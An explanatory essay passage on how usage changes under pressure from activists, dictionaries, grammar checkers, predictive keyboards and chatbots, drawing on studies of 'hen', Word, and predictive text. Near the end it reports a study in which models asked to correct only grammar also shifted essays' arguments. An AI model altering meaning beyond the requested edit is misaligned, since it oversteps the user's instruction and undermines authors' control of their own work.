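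A newer use of "they", for a particular person who identifies as neither male nor female, spread from transgender and non-binary people and their supporters. *The Washington Post* allowed it in 2015, the Associated Press accepted it in limited cases in 2017, and Merriam-Webster added it to its dictionary in 2019. Public attitudes hardly changed over these years. In Pew Research Center surveys in both 2018 and 2021, about half of Americans said they would be comfortable using a gender-neutral pronoun for someone. The backlash reached the federal government in January 2025, when agencies told employees to remove pronouns from their email signatures.

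Swedish reformers tried a harder change, adding a new pronoun, *hen*, to *han* ("he") and *hon* ("she"). A linguist proposed it in 1966, but it remained almost unknown until feminists and transgender people began using it in the 2000s. In 2012, a children's book that used *hen* throughout started a national argument. That year, the editor of *Dagens Nyheter*, a leading newspaper, told her staff not to use it. The Swedish Academy added it to its word list in 2015.

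Marie Gustafsson Sendén and colleagues surveyed Swedes over these years and found that most disliked "hen" in 2012, but that opinion was clearly more favourable by 2014. Use of the word also rose, but less than approval did, and newspapers still printed "hen" only about once for every few hundred uses of *han* and *hon*. So acceptance of a word can grow much faster than its use, the reverse of what probably happened with "meticulous".

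"Hen" is also one of the few cases where researchers have tested whether new wording affects other attitudes. Margit Tavits and Efrén Pérez had Swedes describe a cartoon figure using an assigned pronoun. Those assigned "hen" thought of men less readily than those assigned "han", and this was associated with more favourable views of women and gay people in public life. The researchers measured opinions in the same session, so the effect may not have lasted.

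In all three cases, activists began the change, and most newspapers and dictionaries followed after it was visible. Their approval probably helped, particularly by showing cautious writers that a form was respectable, but it was not enough on its own. Merriam-Webster's largest dictionary listed another gender-neutral pronoun, "thon", from 1934, but its editors dropped it in 1961 because so few people used it.

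### Spelling and grammar checkers

In 1997 Microsoft Word began to put green wavy lines under suspected grammar mistakes as people typed, before an editor saw the text. Curzan argues that Word's grammar checker may be the most powerful prescriptive authority in the English-speaking world, although few users know who wrote its rules and linguists have paid it little attention.

Word's grammar checker has clearly reached many writers. A British teacher of English commented on Language Log that he had never heard of any objection to "which" until Word underlined it, even with the program set to British English. Owen suspects that the checker made many American writers switch to "that" before an editor saw their work. This could be true of recent manuscripts, but it can't explain much of the change that Hinrichs and his co-authors found, since their latest texts date from 1992.

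The available measurements concern mistakes more than style. Andrea Lunsford and Karen Lunsford examined essays that American first-year students wrote in the mid-2000s. Misspelling had been by far the most common error in a similar study from the 1980s, but in these essays it ranked fifth, and the most common error was a wrong word. Spelling checkers probably contributed to both changes, since a student who mistypes "definitely" can accept the suggestion "defiantly". The essays don't show whether students could spell any better without a checker.

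People can also come to rely on the checker. Dennis Galletta and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh had 33 students proofread a business letter in Word. Students with high verbal test scores missed about 5 errors on average with the checker off and about 16 with it on. They presumably assumed that text without an underline was correct. The groups were small, but the difference suggests that software also influences how people treat the words it doesn't mark.

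### Predictive keyboards

Predictive text is much more like a language model than a grammar checker is, because it suggests the next word before the writer types it, rather than flagging words already written. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) tested whether its suggestions affect what people write.

The researchers had 109 people each write captions for 12 photographs on their phones, for a total of 1,308 captions. Each person wrote four captions with each of three keyboards. One always displayed three suggested words, one displayed them only when the prediction system's confidence was fairly high, and one never did. The suggestions came from a small language model that the researchers had trained on other captions. To compare all three keyboards by the same measure, they counted a word as predictable if it would have been among the three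 suggestions before the writer typed its first letter, even if the keyboard wasn't displaying suggestions at the time.

| Suggestions | Predictable words | Other words | Total words | Average share predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 8.3 | 5.6 | 13.9 | 61% |
| Only when confident | 7.5 | 5.8 | 13.4 | 57% |
| Never | 7.9 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 55% |

People who always saw suggestions wrote captions with about one fewer word that the system hadn't predicted (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 1.6), while the number of predictable words did not clearly rise. A later, exploratory analysis found that many of the missing words may have been adjectives, especially colours. Arnold and colleagues think that suggestions sometimes lead people to skip a word. For example, someone about to write "green tennis court" sees "tennis", taps it and leaves out "green".

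The participants preferred the keyboard that did this most. When asked which keyboard best helped them be accurate, specific and fast, they chose constant suggestions 206 times and no suggestions 20 times. They also made fewer typing errors with suggestions. A company that improves its keyboard based on what users like therefore has little reason to notice the missing adjectives.

Arnold and colleagues warn against applying their figures to commercial keyboards. Captions are short and factual, and people who ignored the suggestions during practice were encouraged to try again with them. But each person switched between keyboards, so differences between people can't explain the result. The study didn't test whether anyone's wording stayed more predictable after the suggestions were removed, so it shows an effect only on text written with them.

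Arnold (2020) reports in a doctoral thesis that suggesting whole phrases made people's writing more predictable than suggesting single words did. When the suggested phrases were slanted towards positive feelings, people wrote more positively. Later experiments with slanted writing assistants found a similar effect for political opinions.

### What chatbots add and what they lack

A chatbot can do the work of a copy editor, a spelling and grammar checker, and a predictive keyboard. When it writes the whole text, it also makes many choices of wording that no style guide covers, and its users, unlike Fowler's readers, don't have to remember any rules.

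People can also ask chatbots to correct writing that copy editors never saw, such as emails, school essays and online comments. In the formula for "that" and "which", *e* was close to zero for most everyday writing before software began to correct it. If people now have a model revise half of that writing, and the model changes 60% of the "which"es in the text it revises, *e* rises to 30% across all of that writing, even though nobody's own preference has changed.

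Human copy editors mostly avoid changing a text's meaning. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) describes a study of 189 journal articles in which 34.5% of copy editors' changes concerned typing, grammar or style, and only 5.5% altered the meaning. Models appear more likely to alter it. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked models to correct only the grammar in students' essays, the models also shifted what the essays argued. A copy editor also usually sends the changes back to the author, who can reject them one by one.

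A chatbot can also adapt to each user, for instance by writing British English for one person and American English for another. This probably makes people more willing to accept its text, but like other user settings, it weakens any attempt to shift everyone's usage in the same direction. American copy editors, by contrast, mostly pushed in one direction, whatever the author preferred.

Chatbots mostly lack a stable, public rule that other people enforce. The advice to avoid "which" in restrictive clauses has stayed in print since 1959. Teachers, editors and Microsoft's programmers could all apply it without consulting each other, and an editor at one press corrected the habits a writer had picked up at another. No one teaches students to prefer the words a chatbot uses unusually often, and a company's next model may stop using them. When human editors act on such words, they are more likely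 to remove them than to add them.

Publishers can supply the missing rule by giving a chatbot their style guide and telling it to correct every manuscript to match. The model would apply the rule more thoroughly than a tired copy editor, but the publisher, not the developer, would have chosen it.
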